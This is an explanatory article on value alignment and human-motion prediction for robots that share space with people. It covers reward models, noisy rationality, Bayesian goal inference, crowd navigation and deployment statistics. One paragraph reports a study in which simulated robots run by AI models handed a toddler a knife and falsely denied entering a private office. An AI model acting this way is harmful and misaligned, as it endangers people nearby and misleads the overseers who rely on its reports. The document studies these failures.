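# Modelling human behaviour and value alignment in physical human-robot interaction

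## What does it mean to align a robot that shares space with people?

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies machines working within reach of people, such as arms that hand over tools, carts that cross hospital corridors and humanoids that tidy a living room. Value alignment is the wider problem in artificial intelligence of getting a machine to act as people want and in ways they would accept. The two subjects overlap wherever a robot's movements should depend on what someone nearby is doing, expects or prefers. They hardly overlapped for much of the history of industrial robotics, because factories kept robots behind fences and engineers programmed each motion in advance.

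Most of the difficulties of aligning a robot that shares space with people appear when a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a seated person and an open laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar scene, in which an arm brings a mug down from a cabinet while somebody sits nearby. The arm could make a mistake by anyone's standard, such as tilting the mug so far that coffee spills, or one that depends on this person's preferences, such as carrying the mug higher above the table than they like.

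### Three problems at one table

Suppose the person reaches for the laptop just as the mug comes by. The arm has to predict the reach early enough to slow down or go around. The person also has to predict the arm. The mug could be heading for the coaster at their elbow or for the far end of the table, and they can judge only from the arm's motion, so that motion has to make the destination clear. The robot also has to learn what the person wants, because they may want the mug kept low, or well clear of the laptop, without ever having said so.

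A robot can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the others. For example, an arm can predict every reach and always stop in time, but still carry the mug too high. Even if it has learned the right height, it can make the person flinch because they cannot tell where it is going. Solving one problem can also worsen another, since a swerve that keeps the mug clear of a predicted reach may disguise its destination.

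All three problems use the same terms. A trajectory is the path a robot or person takes through space over time, so the same curve at half the speed is a different trajectory. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from the person. Reward weights, written θ, are numbers that represent how much a person cares about each feature. A trajectory's reward for that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for human effort, reasonably assuming that people would rather not push the robot at all.

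The robot can carry the mug along two routes, each scored from 0 to 1 on height above the table and closeness to the laptop. The low route stays near the table but passes close to the laptop, while the high route stays farther from the laptop but rises higher above the table. One person might mostly dislike height, with weights of −3 for height and −1 for closeness to the laptop. Another might mostly fear for the laptop, with weights of −1 for height and −3 for closeness.

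| Route | Height | Closeness to laptop | Reward if height matters most | Reward if the laptop matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.2 | −2.3 | −1.3 |

Both people dislike the same two things but weigh them differently, so each prefers the route that the other would reject. The robot can measure these features with its sensors, but it can't directly measure the weights a person gives them, which may differ from one task or one day to the next.

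### From one person's preference to a shared norm

Researchers disagree about what alignment means. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that some researchers treat it roughly as a match between the robot's θ and the person's. They think this view probably goes back to an influential 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot pursue one objective that only the person knows. Other researchers mean a fit between values and social norms, or state a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and some never define the term. McKinlay and colleagues propose treating alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that puts abstract values into practice in varied settings and balances the demands of different groups. A single researcher coded the papers,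 and the search stopped at November 2023, before much of the recent work on robots that run on large AI models. Still, the lack of a shared definition is an obstacle, because two laboratories can both report progress on "alignment" when they have measured unrelated things.

For a robot that shares space with people, value alignment means that its physical behaviour serves the preferences of the people it works with and respects the norms that protect everyone it affects. These preferences and norms range from one person's wish that the robot carry a mug low to a shared rule against passing a knife over a child.

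A preference and a norm differ in where the evidence for them comes from and who has the authority to decide. A person who likes the mug low can say so or press the arm down, and the robot need not consult anyone else. When the robot carries a knife over a child, the child does not correct it, and the user's permission would not make the movement acceptable. A weighted sum also represents this norm rather badly, because a large enough gain in speed or convenience could, in principle, outweigh the penalty for passing over the child. Most people would regard the norm as a limit on what the robot may do, whatever the gain.

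### A model of imperfect choice

To learn θ from behaviour, a robot needs some assumption that links what people want to what they do. Perfect rationality is too brittle. If people always took the better option, one careless choice of the high route would prove beyond doubt that the person did not mind height. The usual replacement is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always:

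P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. β is the confidence coefficient, and high values mean that behaviour follows the assumed reward closely. For the person who dislikes height, the low route's reward exceeds the high route's by 1. They pick the low route 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

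The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of both options changes nothing. Choices alone also can't separate β from the size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β gives the same predictions. Losey and colleagues omit β from the formula, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1 and letting the scale of the rewards serve the same function.

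The model has origins in several fields. In choice theory, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a rule of this family in 1959 from an axiom about how the odds between two options behave when other options are added or removed. The economist Daniel McFadden later turned it into a standard tool for studying decisions such as how people travel to work. The name Boltzmann comes from statistical physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system occupies a state of a given energy. Losey and colleagues took the model from cognitive science, where researchers had used it to describe how people work out one another's goals, and from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The maximum-entropy version considers all the probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the average features of the observed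 behaviour and picks the one that assumes least about everything else. That distribution has the same exponential form as the model.

The robot can now learn from a person's choice by Bayesian updating. It starts with a degree of belief in each possibility and adjusts it in proportion to how well that possibility predicted the choice. Suppose the robot begins evenly split between the two sets of weights in the table, with β at 1, and the person chooses the low route. Somebody who dislikes height would do that 73% of the time, and somebody anxious about the laptop 27%, so the robot's belief that height matters most rises from 50% to 73%. A second low choice raises it to 88%. With β at 3, a single choice would have raised it to 95%, and with β at 0, no number of choices would have changed it. If β is too high, the robot will become too confident after one mistaken choice. People also depart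 from the model in systematic ways that no value of β can capture.

The same formula applies to all three problems at the table. The robot can use it to predict what the person will do from the weights, or to infer the weights from what the person did. With the roles reversed, the formula can also model how the person infers the arm's goal by watching it.

### What contact changes

Robots and chatbots both have to infer what somebody wants from imperfect signals. A chatbot can make its user wait ten seconds for a reply, but a robot arm that touches someone's hand has only milliseconds to respond. Exact reasoning about uncertain weights takes longer than that. Losey and colleagues cite a 2017 result in which the solvers of the time could not finish a toy problem with a four-dimensional state within one second. The seven-jointed arm in their own experiments has 14 dimensions of position and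 velocity, not counting the unknown weights.

Large general-purpose models are much slower. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra directed physical arms to stand three bottles upright. The median time was 16.6 minutes. New control tools cut this to 4 minutes by letting the model send several commands without waiting for a fresh response each time. A simpler system running beneath the model therefore has to handle responses to touch.

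Harm is also harder to undo, since a user can ignore a bad paragraph and ask for another but cannot reverse a burn from spilled coffee. This restricts how a robot may learn, because it cannot safely find out by trial and error how close to a face is too close. The people at risk may also never have agreed to take part. Unlike someone who opens a chat, a visitor walking past the table or a child crawling under it hasn't chosen to interact with the robot, and a θ learned from the owner's behaviour contains no information about either of them.

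Contact does have one advantage, which is that a person can communicate through the direction, strength and timing of a push. Engineers have traditionally treated such pushes as disturbances. Losey and colleagues argue that people mostly push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, and that a deliberate push is therefore evidence about θ. They apply the noisily rational model, in which a push is more likely if it would lead to a higher reward, assuming the robot behaves well from then on. The evidence is noisy, though, because someone who presses on a many-jointed arm to lower the mug may also tilt it by accident.

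AI models that behave well in conversation do not reliably behave well when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Another, Fable 5.1, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict how often the models would fail in a real home or office. The comparison between the written and simulated tests matters more, because the situations were the same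 and only the means of acting differed.

The simpler layer that handles touch is usually impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985 and which Losey and colleagues call the most prevalent approach in the field. The controller makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. At each instant it commands a torque equal to K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity). The stiffness K sets how strongly the arm pulls back towards the path, and the damping B keeps it from bouncing when it gets there. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons (roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water) moves the arm 10 centimetres off course; at 1,000 newtons per metre, the same push moves it 2 centimetres. The calculation is short enough for a processor to repeat it many times a second. When the person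 lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to its path. Impedance control makes contact gentler, but it doesn't change θ, so the mug returns to the height the person objected to and they have to push again.

### Where robots stand in late 2026

Most robots raise few of these questions yet. Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most deployed robots as single-purpose machines. Fewer robots move among people. The federation counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026).

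The federation counted about 7,000 humanoids for 2025, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports more than twice as many. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the counts differ partly because the federation leaves out consumer and military machines, and its 7,000 are all taller than 140 centimetres. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100, Counterpoint's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone.

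Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of the year, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Forecasts for the whole year range from more than 50,000, in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), to 90,000, which The Straits Times attributes to Bank of America. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, Counterpoint's total for the year would be close to the lower forecast.

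Few of these machines do ordinary work. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports, using Counterpoint's data, that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection or research. Shops, theme parks and public transport have driven the growth since then, while factories and warehouses are still mostly running trials. The federation adds that many applications need teleoperation, where a person steers the robot from a distance.

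Robots mainly lack reliability, which varies enormously with how narrow the job is. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that a purpose-built machine from the French startup Gobano folded towels through an 18-hour shift with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's output. General-purpose robots in unfamiliar places do much worse. The Californian company Figure sent humanoids into 30 homes they had never encountered to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots fully finished the task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

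Handling objects is harder for these systems than moving around. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid, and Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once despite having been told it was fragile. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across the benchmark. Yet Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that, at some manipulation tasks, general models of this kind have already beaten specialised vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

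Athletic displays are a poor guide to how well a robot will cope around people. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, uses the term "blind gymnast" for a robot that has practised in simulation and performs its routine superbly, but fails when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. At Gobano's 99.5%, an arm that carried ten mugs of coffee a day would fail about once every three weeks, and a dropped mug matters more than a badly folded towel. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years, though three years ago he thought it would probably not happen in his lifetime.

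## How does a robot predict what a person will do next?

When the seated person's hand leaves the edge of the table, the robot arm holding the mug has a second or two to predict where the hand is going. It could assume that the hand will keep its current speed and direction. This works over short intervals, but the robot will not predict that the hand will turn or stop at the laptop. Planning-based predictors do better by assuming that people move for a reason and testing which reason fits the movement so far. Learned forecasters find patterns in recordings of people, usually without explicitly modelling why those people moved.

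### From a reach to a map of probabilities

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, set out the planning-based approach for robots that move among people on foot. They assumed that people move fairly efficiently towards their intended destinations. They modelled walking as a Markov decision process, in which each action takes a person from one state to another at some cost, and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the costs that best explained earlier walks. Because these costs depend on features of the surroundings, such as closeness to an obstacle, rather than particular locations, the predictor can also be used in a rearranged room or a building it has no data from. A robot can then use the predictions to plan a route that balances its own travel time against the disruption it causes to pedestrians.

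The same method works for a hand at the table. The robot first lists the possible goals, say the laptop, 40 centimetres straight ahead of the hand, and a notebook, 30 centimetres to its right. To keep the sums short, suppose the hand moves in 10-centimetre steps forward, back, left or right.

The robot then scores each step against each goal. A simple rule is to add the length of the step to the distance left to the goal afterwards, and make the total negative. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to people walking. In units of 10 centimetres, a forward step scores −4 if the person wants the laptop, because the hand moves one unit and has three left to go. A step to either side scores about −5.1, and a step back scores −6. The noisily rational model, with β set to 1, turns these scores into probabilities.

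| Step of the hand | Probability if the goal is the laptop (rounded) | Probability if the goal is the notebook (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 56% | 18% |
| Right | 18% | 57% |
| Left | 18% | 8% |
| Back | 8% | 18% |

When the hand moves forward, the robot updates its belief in each goal by Bayes' rule, as it did for the reward weights. If it started with equal belief in both goals, its belief in the laptop rises to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.18), or 76%. A second forward step, with probabilities recalculated from the hand's new position, raises it to 93% when the hand is halfway to the laptop.

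Finally, the robot predicts where the hand will move. For each goal, it works out the probability of every possible next step, weights these by its belief in the goal, and adds the results across goals. After the two forward steps, the forecast puts 55% on the spot 10 centimetres nearer the laptop, 19% on the spot to the right, 16% on the left and 10% on a retreat. The robot repeats the calculation from each of those spots to forecast as far ahead as it needs to plan, and the probability spreads over more spots with time. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on the robot's route where the chance of a collision with the person exceeds 1%.

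The main weakness of this method is that it covers only the goals on the robot's list. The robot's beliefs about those goals always add up to 1, so if the person is reaching for an unlisted pen, all the belief is still split between the laptop and the notebook. Whichever object better fits the person's movement gains belief, even if the fit is poor, and the robot can become confident in a wrong prediction.

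### What the robot does when its model stops fitting

Fisac and colleagues deal with this by having the robot infer β as well. They treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, whereas psychologists had usually read it as a measure of how rational a person is. Somebody who steps around spilled coffee that the robot's sensors have missed is behaving sensibly, but looks erratic to a robot whose model predicts a straight line. The robot holds the reward fixed and adjusts β to account for the mismatch between its predictions and the person's behaviour.

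Suppose the hand can either carry on towards the laptop or turn aside, that the two options differ in reward by 1, and that the robot considers β = 0 and β = 3 equally likely. With β at 3, the model gives turning aside a probability of 5%. With β at 0, both options get 50%. If the hand turns aside, the belief in β = 0 becomes

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 91%.

After one surprising step, the robot has gone from an even split to near-certainty that its model predicts the person poorly. Its forecast widens as a result, and the probability it gives to a next step towards the laptop falls from 73% to 54%. The robot regains confidence in its model more slowly, because a step towards the laptop is only 1.9 times as likely under β = 3 as under β = 0. The person has to take four such steps before the robot again considers β = 3 more likely.

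The full method uses about ten logarithmically spaced values of β and can update their probabilities jointly with those of the listed goals. Between observations, it also moves the probabilities closer to equal, so that old evidence counts for less than new evidence.

To test the adaptive version, the team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them alongside a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same room. They compared it with a version that fixed β at 0.05, and so relied little on its model of the person, and another that fixed β at 10. When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version usually kept farther away from them and also reached its destination sooner. When people headed for an unlisted goal, it kept about the same distance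 from them as the other versions did but reached its destination several seconds sooner.

This result is attractive because the robot was both safer and faster, whereas caution usually slows a robot down. But the people in the test were recorded, so they could not react to it, and the method assumes that people ignore the robot. The team also flew a small real quadcopter around a walking person, but only as a demonstration.

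Setting β to 0 is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it models a person who picks each step at random, and random steps mostly cancel out. After ten steps of 10 centimetres, a random walker is typically about 32 centimetres from the start, while someone walking straight to a goal that is not in the robot's model is a metre away. The forecast therefore puts most of its probability near the person and very little where a purposeful walker would be. Frequent replanning makes up for some of this, because each new forecast starts from the person's current position.

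### How long it takes to notice

A robot can only widen its forecast once it has seen enough odd behaviour. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, worked out how long that takes. They treated the learning algorithm as a system whose state is the robot's current belief, which the person's actions change. Standard tools from control theory can then find the shortest and longest times any sequence of actions could take to bring the belief to a chosen level.

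They applied this to a confidence-aware predictor in a simulated bookshop, where the robot assumed that a person walking at 0.6 metres per second was heading for the door. Starting from an even split between β = 0 and β = 1, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that its model was wrong, during which the person would have walked between about 0.5 and 1.6 metres. These are best-case times, which assume that the person moves in the way that reveals the error fastest. Detection was quick in the open space near the door, where a person can walk away from it. It was slower in a cramped corner, where any move that avoids the shelves could lead to the door or somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more careful around people in tight spaces. A table crowded with a laptop, a mug and two arms is also a tight space.

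The delay is longer if the robot starts out confident in its model. In the example with β at 0 or 3, one surprising step moved the robot from an even split to more than 90% belief that β was 0. If it starts out 90% confident in its model, it needs two such steps, and at 99% it needs three. A robot that has watched a person behave predictably all morning will have this kind of confidence, unless it gives less weight to old evidence.

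A robot can use the same analysis to decide how long to plan for several possible human actions before committing to one prediction. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver, who might go straight or also turn. One planner guarded against both possibilities throughout and was safe but slow. Another committed to its best guess after a third of a second, and when it started with equal probabilities for the two actions, the cars overlapped by 0.76 metres on average. A third waited for the longest time that, according to the analysis, it could take to infer what the driver would do. It kept the cars 0.55 metres apart on average and finished 3.4 metres from its destination, compared with 6.9 metres for the planner that never committed.

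Faster computers help with a different delay, the time needed to turn a belief into a map. The original calculation runs through every combination of position, action, goal and β, so demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) replaced this calculation with a simulation of 8,192 walkers. Each walker gets a goal and a value of β drawn from the robot's current beliefs, then takes noisily rational steps. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, and the places where they end up form the map.

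A ten-step forecast for one person took 8 milliseconds. Plain Python code on an ordinary processor took 2.5 seconds, so the team reports a 300-fold speed-up. Compiled code on the same processor took about a quarter of a second, which makes the gain closer to 30-fold. A quarter of a second is still too slow, because a person and a robot approaching each other can close more than half a metre in that time.

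Lu and colleagues ran a wheeled robot at up to 1.1 metres per second in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room where people walked between random goals. The system produced 45 forecasts per second with two people, and 11 with five people and 21 possible goals. At first the robot was too cautious, because the combined forecasts for several people covered most of the free floor. The team fixed this by having the model treat fast movement as very unlikely for anyone standing still, which presumably makes its forecasts worse when someone sets off abruptly. Faster computing would not have fixed the excessive caution or the other problems the team saw. The robot had near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. Some forecasts went straight through obstacles, and people often changed course because of the robot.

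### Forecasts learned from recordings

A learned forecaster is a neural network that predicts the next moments of a movement from the most recent ones. Its developers train it on recordings, and it doesn't need a list of goals. They usually judge it by its average displacement error, which is the distance between the forecast and true positions, averaged over the whole forecast.

Suitable recordings of people working near robots are scarce, so recent projects use other data. *Grasping the Future* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the movement of hands and the objects they handle. It was trained on 74,312 trajectories, 62,562 of them from internet videos. Given half a second of movement, it predicts the next four and a half seconds, which is long enough to cover most of a reach across a table. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) describes a more general motion model. It had no training on pedestrian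 forecasting, but its results came close to those of established specialised methods such as Social-LSTM, a network built for crowds.

Simple extrapolation can predict some movements about as well as a learned model. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2026) tests predictions of how an object will move while two people carry it together. On 22 test recordings, a learned model made smaller errors than both a conventional planner that steered the object towards its goal and an extrapolation that assumed the object would keep its present velocity. Almost all of the model's advantage over extrapolation came from predicting rotation, and the two were about equally accurate for movement in a line. The test used only two pairs of carriers, all from the research group.

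Other projects use vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in words. These projects try to predict goals that nobody listed in advance, which the planning-based predictor at the table cannot do. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to take a video and propose up to five things the person might be trying to do, and a second model to pick the most plausible. This is close to Ziebart and colleagues' approach, except that the system writes its own list of goals and uses a network to choose among them instead of explicitly calculating rewards.

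On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people's intentions in videos, the selecting model got 85% right on the test set, compared with 78% for humans and 58% for the best earlier system. These figures somewhat overstate its ability. A language model that answered without the video scored 52%, although guessing among five options would give 20%, so the wording of the questions must reveal a good deal about the answers. Performance fell sharply without the answer options, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. The two-stage system's answers then shared only 19% of their words with the reference answers, slightly less than those of an ordinary vision-language model with no training for the task. Counting shared words is a strict test, because "make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" have none in common, but the ordinary model also scored higher on a measure of similarity in meaning.

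A description of someone's intention, such as "She wants the laptop", also isn't enough to predict where her elbow will be in 400 milliseconds. *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sensible way to combine language models with a probabilistic system in a robot that a person operates. Given a description of the task, a vision-language model and a text-only language model rate which objects and places are likely to matter. The probabilistic system uses those ratings as its starting probabilities and updates them from what the operator does. At the table, the language model could add the pen to the list of likely objects, and the probabilistic system could then determine whether the hand is moving towards it.

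### Assumed purposes against learned habits

Whether it helps a robot to assume that a person acts with a purpose depends on how much data the robot has and how wrong the assumption is. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, varied both in a driving simulation. Two trucks blocked the centre and right lanes ahead of a robot car, and a simulated human driver approached from behind. The robot did best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who would slow down to make room. A robot that did not foresee this would wait for the human to pass.

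The theory-based robot modelled the driver as maximising a weighted sum of features, such as staying in lane and avoiding other cars, so it only had to learn the weights. The black-box robot used a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. Both started with data on the driver alone on the road. With only this data, the theory-based robot already merged in front of the driver, because its model predicted that a driver who dislikes collisions would brake for a car that pulls in. It then improved with recordings of the driver near another car.

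The black-box robot learned nothing useful from the same recordings, in which the other car had only a mild effect on the driver. Gathering its own experience did not help either. It initially predicted that the driver would not yield, so it never tried to merge and never observed the driver yielding. It caught up only when the researchers gave it examples of the best possible behaviour, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. A third robot, which learned what to do by trial and error without predicting the driver, took several orders of magnitude more data and never matched the others.

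This first comparison favoured the theory, because the simulated driver was built to follow it. Swamy and colleagues then broke the theory's assumptions in eight ways. Some drivers had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, some panicked, and one aggressively tried to stay in front. The theory-based robot still did better at first, and the black-box robot often matched it later but never surpassed it. The theory-based robot's advantage was partly luck, because the theory wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, and this error led a short-sighted planner into a merge that helped it later. The researchers expect black-box models to do better in general, given enough data of the right kind, and they warn that a wrong theory could do harm in other tasks. No real person drove in any of these experiments. The finding I would expect to last is that a robot that avoids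 a situation because of its predictions will not collect the evidence that could correct them.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested robot motion predictors with real people in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. Eighty participants in Michigan and Toulouse worked in pairs, carrying coloured blocks across a cramped room to build towers while a robot drove back and forth between them. Each pair did this five times, with the same robot planner but a different predictor each time. One condition ignored people, another assumed they would stand still, and a third assumed they would keep moving at a constant velocity. The other two used a large learned network and a planner that expected people to share the work of avoiding collisions.

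Average displacement error did not reliably predict how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. The planner built on an assumption of cooperation did not improve on the simpler predictors. One reason displacement error is unreliable is that very different forecasts can have the same average error. If a forecast places the person's hand 20 centimetres too far from the mug, the arm may hit the hand, whereas the same error in the other direction causes only a needless detour. Swamy and colleagues had warned, based on simulations, that better predictions do not always produce better plans. A lower displacement error alone therefore does not show that a robot will be better to work beside.

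### Whether the person is better off

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had participants share a task with a robot at close quarters, once with a robot that planned its movements around them and once with a robot that took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, participants finished 5.57% faster, moved at the same time as the robot 19.9% more, and stayed 15.1% farther from it. In questionnaires, they also said they felt safer and more comfortable with it and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

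The robot's idle time fell by 17.3%, but the person's fell by only 2.96%. The comparison was between two complete ways of moving, one of which did not account for the person, so it supports planning around people in general but does not show how accurate the robot's predictions need to be.

For a robot arm, the uncertainty of a forecast can matter as much as the predicted position. Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, had a simulated arm watch one second of a recorded reach, predict the rest, and plan around it. Their planner penalises closeness to each of the person's joints, and the penalty is larger when the joint's predicted position is less certain. At a distance of 30 centimetres, a wrist whose predicted position has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres adds a penalty of 1/36. If the standard deviation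 is 15 centimetres, the penalty is 1/4, nine times as large, and the arm would have to stay 90 centimetres away to reduce it to 1/36. The planner balances this penalty against other aims, including keeping the gripper where the person can see it, which tends to pull the arm closer. When the person and the arm reached for objects that were far apart, the method kept a safer distance than an earlier planner that assumed the person would stay still.

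Those weights determine whether the robot or the person benefits from an accurate prediction. A robot that predicts where a person's hand is going can use the prediction to give way or to move through the gap first. Stratton and colleagues found that when their robots navigated more efficiently, the people around them often became slower and less comfortable.

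## What changes when the person reacts to the robot?

Most of the predictors described so far forecast where a person would go if the robot were not there. But people react to robots by slowing down, stepping aside or hurrying to get past first. A robot that ignores these reactions when planning can be too cautious to move through a crowd. If it takes them into account, it can learn to make people yield.

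### The robot that finds no way through

Trautman and Krause (2010) called the timid failure the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that removing uncertainty from the robot's forecasts would not be enough to solve the problem, even though a forecast spreads over more of the floor the further ahead it reaches. Even if the robot knew everybody's future path exactly, each extra person would take up some of a fixed area of floor, so the robot's best remaining path could only get worse as the crowd grew.

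Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide. Each person is 50 centimetres wide, with 30 centimetres between them and 35 centimetres between each of them and the nearest wall. The robot is also 50 centimetres wide, so it can't fit through any of these gaps, and even a perfect forecast of the people's current paths would show no way through. If both people move 15 centimetres outwards, the middle gap widens to 60 centimetres and the robot can pass. People make room for one another like this all the time, but a forecast that doesn't account for their reactions to the robot won't include it.

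Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The planner starts with a separate forecast for each of them, the robot included, and multiplies the probabilities to score every combination of paths. It then multiplies this score by a spacing factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly closeness lowers the score. With α at 0.99, a combination keeps 1% of its score if it puts two of them on the same spot, 40% if they are h apart, and 87% if they are 2h apart. In the corridor, the best-scoring combination may well have the people part slightly while the robot aims for the middle. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes what everyone does, and recalculates. If somebody doesn't make room, the new observations outweigh the expectation that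 they would, and the robot goes around.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their robot, which wore a sun hat, had to travel six metres between the buffet and the pizza counter in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. They completed 488 runs with several planners and a human operator. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

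A planner that forecast each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the full joint planner, which modelled cooperation between people and the robot. A simpler joint planner, which assumed that each person had a single known goal, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. It forecast individuals more crudely than the first planner, but was unsafe less than half as often. This is good evidence that better individual forecasts can't substitute for a model of cooperation. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed for people, was always safe but could not get through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre.

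The set-up may explain part of the gap. Many of the non-cooperative planner's failures came from creeping along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough, so a more manoeuvrable robot might have done better. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which Trautman and colleagues think probably influenced the crowd. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot that aligns itself with the flow of pedestrians crossed a busy science museum 20 times without freezing or hitting anyone, but a supervisor had to hold its handle throughout, and visitors may likewise have been making room for the supervisor.

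### A game in a doorway

Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object in *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* that joint prediction assumes cooperation. People have their own aims, and they make room because a collision would be bad for them too. Game theory describes situations like this, where each side's best action depends on what the other does.

Suppose the arm with the mug is on a wheeled base and reaches a narrow doorway just as a person arrives from the other side. Each can go or wait. If only one waits, the one who waits gets a reward of −2. If both wait, each gets −3, and if both go, they collide and each gets −10. The first number in each cell is the robot's reward and the second is the person's.

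| | Person goes | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 0, −2 |
| Robot waits | −2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The robot should go if the person waits and wait if the person goes, and the same holds for the person in response to the robot. "Robot first" and "person first" are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own action. The table doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach, and if each expects the other to wait, they collide.

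There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomly goes 27% of the time and waits otherwise. They collide in 7% of meetings and both wait in 53%. Each loses 2.7 on average, which is worse than always going second.

Sun and colleagues still favour mixed strategies for crowds, because a planner that predicts one exact response from people is too assertive. In their game, which is much more complex than the doorway game, each side has a probability distribution over whole paths and weighs the expected risk of collision against straying from the path it would otherwise take. Their algorithm adjusts the distributions repeatedly until they reach equilibrium, and it runs in real time on a low-power computer. The team demonstrated it on a four-legged robot among real people.

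### Planning through the driver's response

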